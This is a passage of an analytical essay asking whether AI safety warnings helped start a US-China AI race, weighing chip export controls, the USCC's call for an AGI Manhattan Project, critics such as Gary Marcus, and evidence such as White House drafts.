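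The models' visible abilities best explain why senators took superintelligence seriously in 2023. The officials who put the idea aside in 2016 had heard much the same arguments, but the senators could also use ChatGPT. The safety community had become richer and better connected by then, and Hinton and Bengio had publicly changed their minds, though those two were also reacting to the new models. This explanation fails for the chip controls, which came before ChatGPT.

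### The argument over responsibility

In November 2024, the USCC's call for an AGI Manhattan Project started a dispute within the AI safety community. Some members blamed themselves, because Aschenbrenner had developed his ideas among them and with their support. Others replied that he had chosen to write a chapter about beating China, and that most of the community opposed an arms race.

The AI safety community had a harder time disowning the chip controls. One critic in the community considered them a declaration of hostility that pushed the US and Chinese economies apart and so made an arms race more attractive to both countries. Others in the community saw the controls as an achievement. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a post written for that audience, calls them "arguably the most important compute governance regulations" so far.

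Gary Marcus, a critic from outside the AI safety movement, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, gave AI companies free publicity by announcing that AGI was close. He says this publicity made the companies rich and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this may be partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive towards Anthropic. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who complains that the doomers' claims "whet Hegseth's appetite" while their theories did not account for an official like him.

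The link to Hegseth is the weakest part of Marcus's argument. The Pentagon already used Claude for classified work, which gave Hegseth a practical reason to want control of it. Marcus also treats the warnings as hype, and AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. But even a true warning can backfire, because an official who is told that AI might take over the world is also being told that it is powerful.

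The AI Now Institute calls this a Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous. It argues that talk of existential risk encourages the idea of an arms race and has led to increasingly aggressive export controls. For the arms race claim, it cites an article that Triolo co-wrote, so the institute and Triolo are not independent sources.

Many members of the AI safety community warned early on against a race. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. They found that more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger. Better information about each team's capability can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and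 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that even talking about a race could encourage carelessness or conflict. The Future of Life Institute has argued that an AGI arms race could lead to the brink of nuclear war.

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI is a race with a single critical point only if progress explodes once AI passes some threshold. Everyone he knew who expected such an explosion also expected to lose control of the resulting AI. He added that anyone who thought an explosion was science fiction had little reason to be sure that winning was crucial. Aschenbrenner later took a third position, expecting the explosion but thinking that people could probably stay in control. He relied on most of what the safety community had taught him, but many of its members rejected his optimism about control.

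Another defence is that states would have noticed AI anyway. This is convincing for AI in general, given China's 2017 AI plan and the Pentagon's interest. It is less convincing for AGI, which officials had dismissed in 2016. But Altman's reported pitch to intelligence officials in 2017 suggests that warnings alone were not enough to change their minds.

Staying silent would also have had drawbacks. Without the safety warnings, Biden would probably not have required companies to report their largest training runs, and the government might not have an office that tests frontier models. Trump revoked the reporting rule but kept the office. The companies and investors who wanted fewer rules would have talked to officials about China anyway, and officials would not have heard the other side.

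Some safety writers now argue on the race's own terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would cost perhaps 1% or 2%. At the higher figure:

10 × 0.98 = 9.8.

America would still have almost ten times as much compute as China. This is a good answer to a senator who thinks safety means losing to China, but it also accepts the senator's view that a safety rule has to protect America's lead.

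The defence works well for the scientists who testified in 2023. They asked for licences, tests and cooperation with China, none of which would have hurried anyone towards AGI. It is weaker for the people who designed the chip controls, because the controls were aimed at China and outlasted the president who imposed them. Some controls were probably coming anyway, so the designers are responsible only for their timing and breadth.

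### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Some of the existing evidence comes from fewer sources than the number of citations suggests. For example, three works draw on a single Axios column from January 2025, which paraphrased unnamed Biden officials as having "basically said" that nothing mattered except beating China in AI. Transformer repeats the line without the word "basically", Amadori and colleagues attribute the reporters' own words to Jake Sullivan, and Rendall and colleagues also cite the column.

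Dated drafts would be much better evidence. Take the six RAND recommendations that Senator Ted Cruz recognised in Biden's 2023 order. Suppose that each had an 80% chance of getting into the order without RAND, independently of the others:

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26.

All six would then appear by coincidence about a quarter of the time. If each had only a 30% chance, all six would appear less than once in a thousand times (0.3^6 ≈ 0.0007). White House drafts from before RAND's involvement would show which case is closer to the truth.

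Drafts, emails and memos could also reveal beliefs that officials chose not to publish. An early version of NSM-25 that discussed AGI or a decisive lead would suggest that the drafters believed in the race. Emails among the USCC's commissioners might show whether any of them had read *Situational Awareness* before voting. The older rivalry explains the 2022 chip controls well enough if the memos behind them discuss only supercomputers and weapons, but not if the memos contain forecasts of AGI.

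The public can request Biden's White House records from January 2030, five years after he left office, though he can keep some confidential advice closed until 2037. Congressional committees can request the records sooner. Researchers can interview officials now. To guard against hindsight, they could ask for notes made at the time and include officials who lost the arguments and have no reason to make the winning side look good.

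Britain took the safety arguments at least as seriously as the United States did. It held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, invited China, and set up a safety institute. If such arguments were enough to start a race, Britain should have been among the first to join. Yet Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) reports that participants in its discussions warned against reducing competition with China to a "technology arms race" and suggested seeking common cause on AI safety.

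The European Union adopted the idea of measuring danger by compute. Its AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's, and attached binding duties to it. According to an article published by the British International Studies Association, the EU still accepts being one AI leader among several.

The comparison is flawed because neither Britain nor the EU could expect to win a race. Aspen Digital's account rules out any prospect of Britain outcompeting China in emerging technologies. The British and European cases therefore show that fear of AI does not lead to a race by itself, but they can't show what that fear adds in a country that already has a rival and most of the world's best chips.
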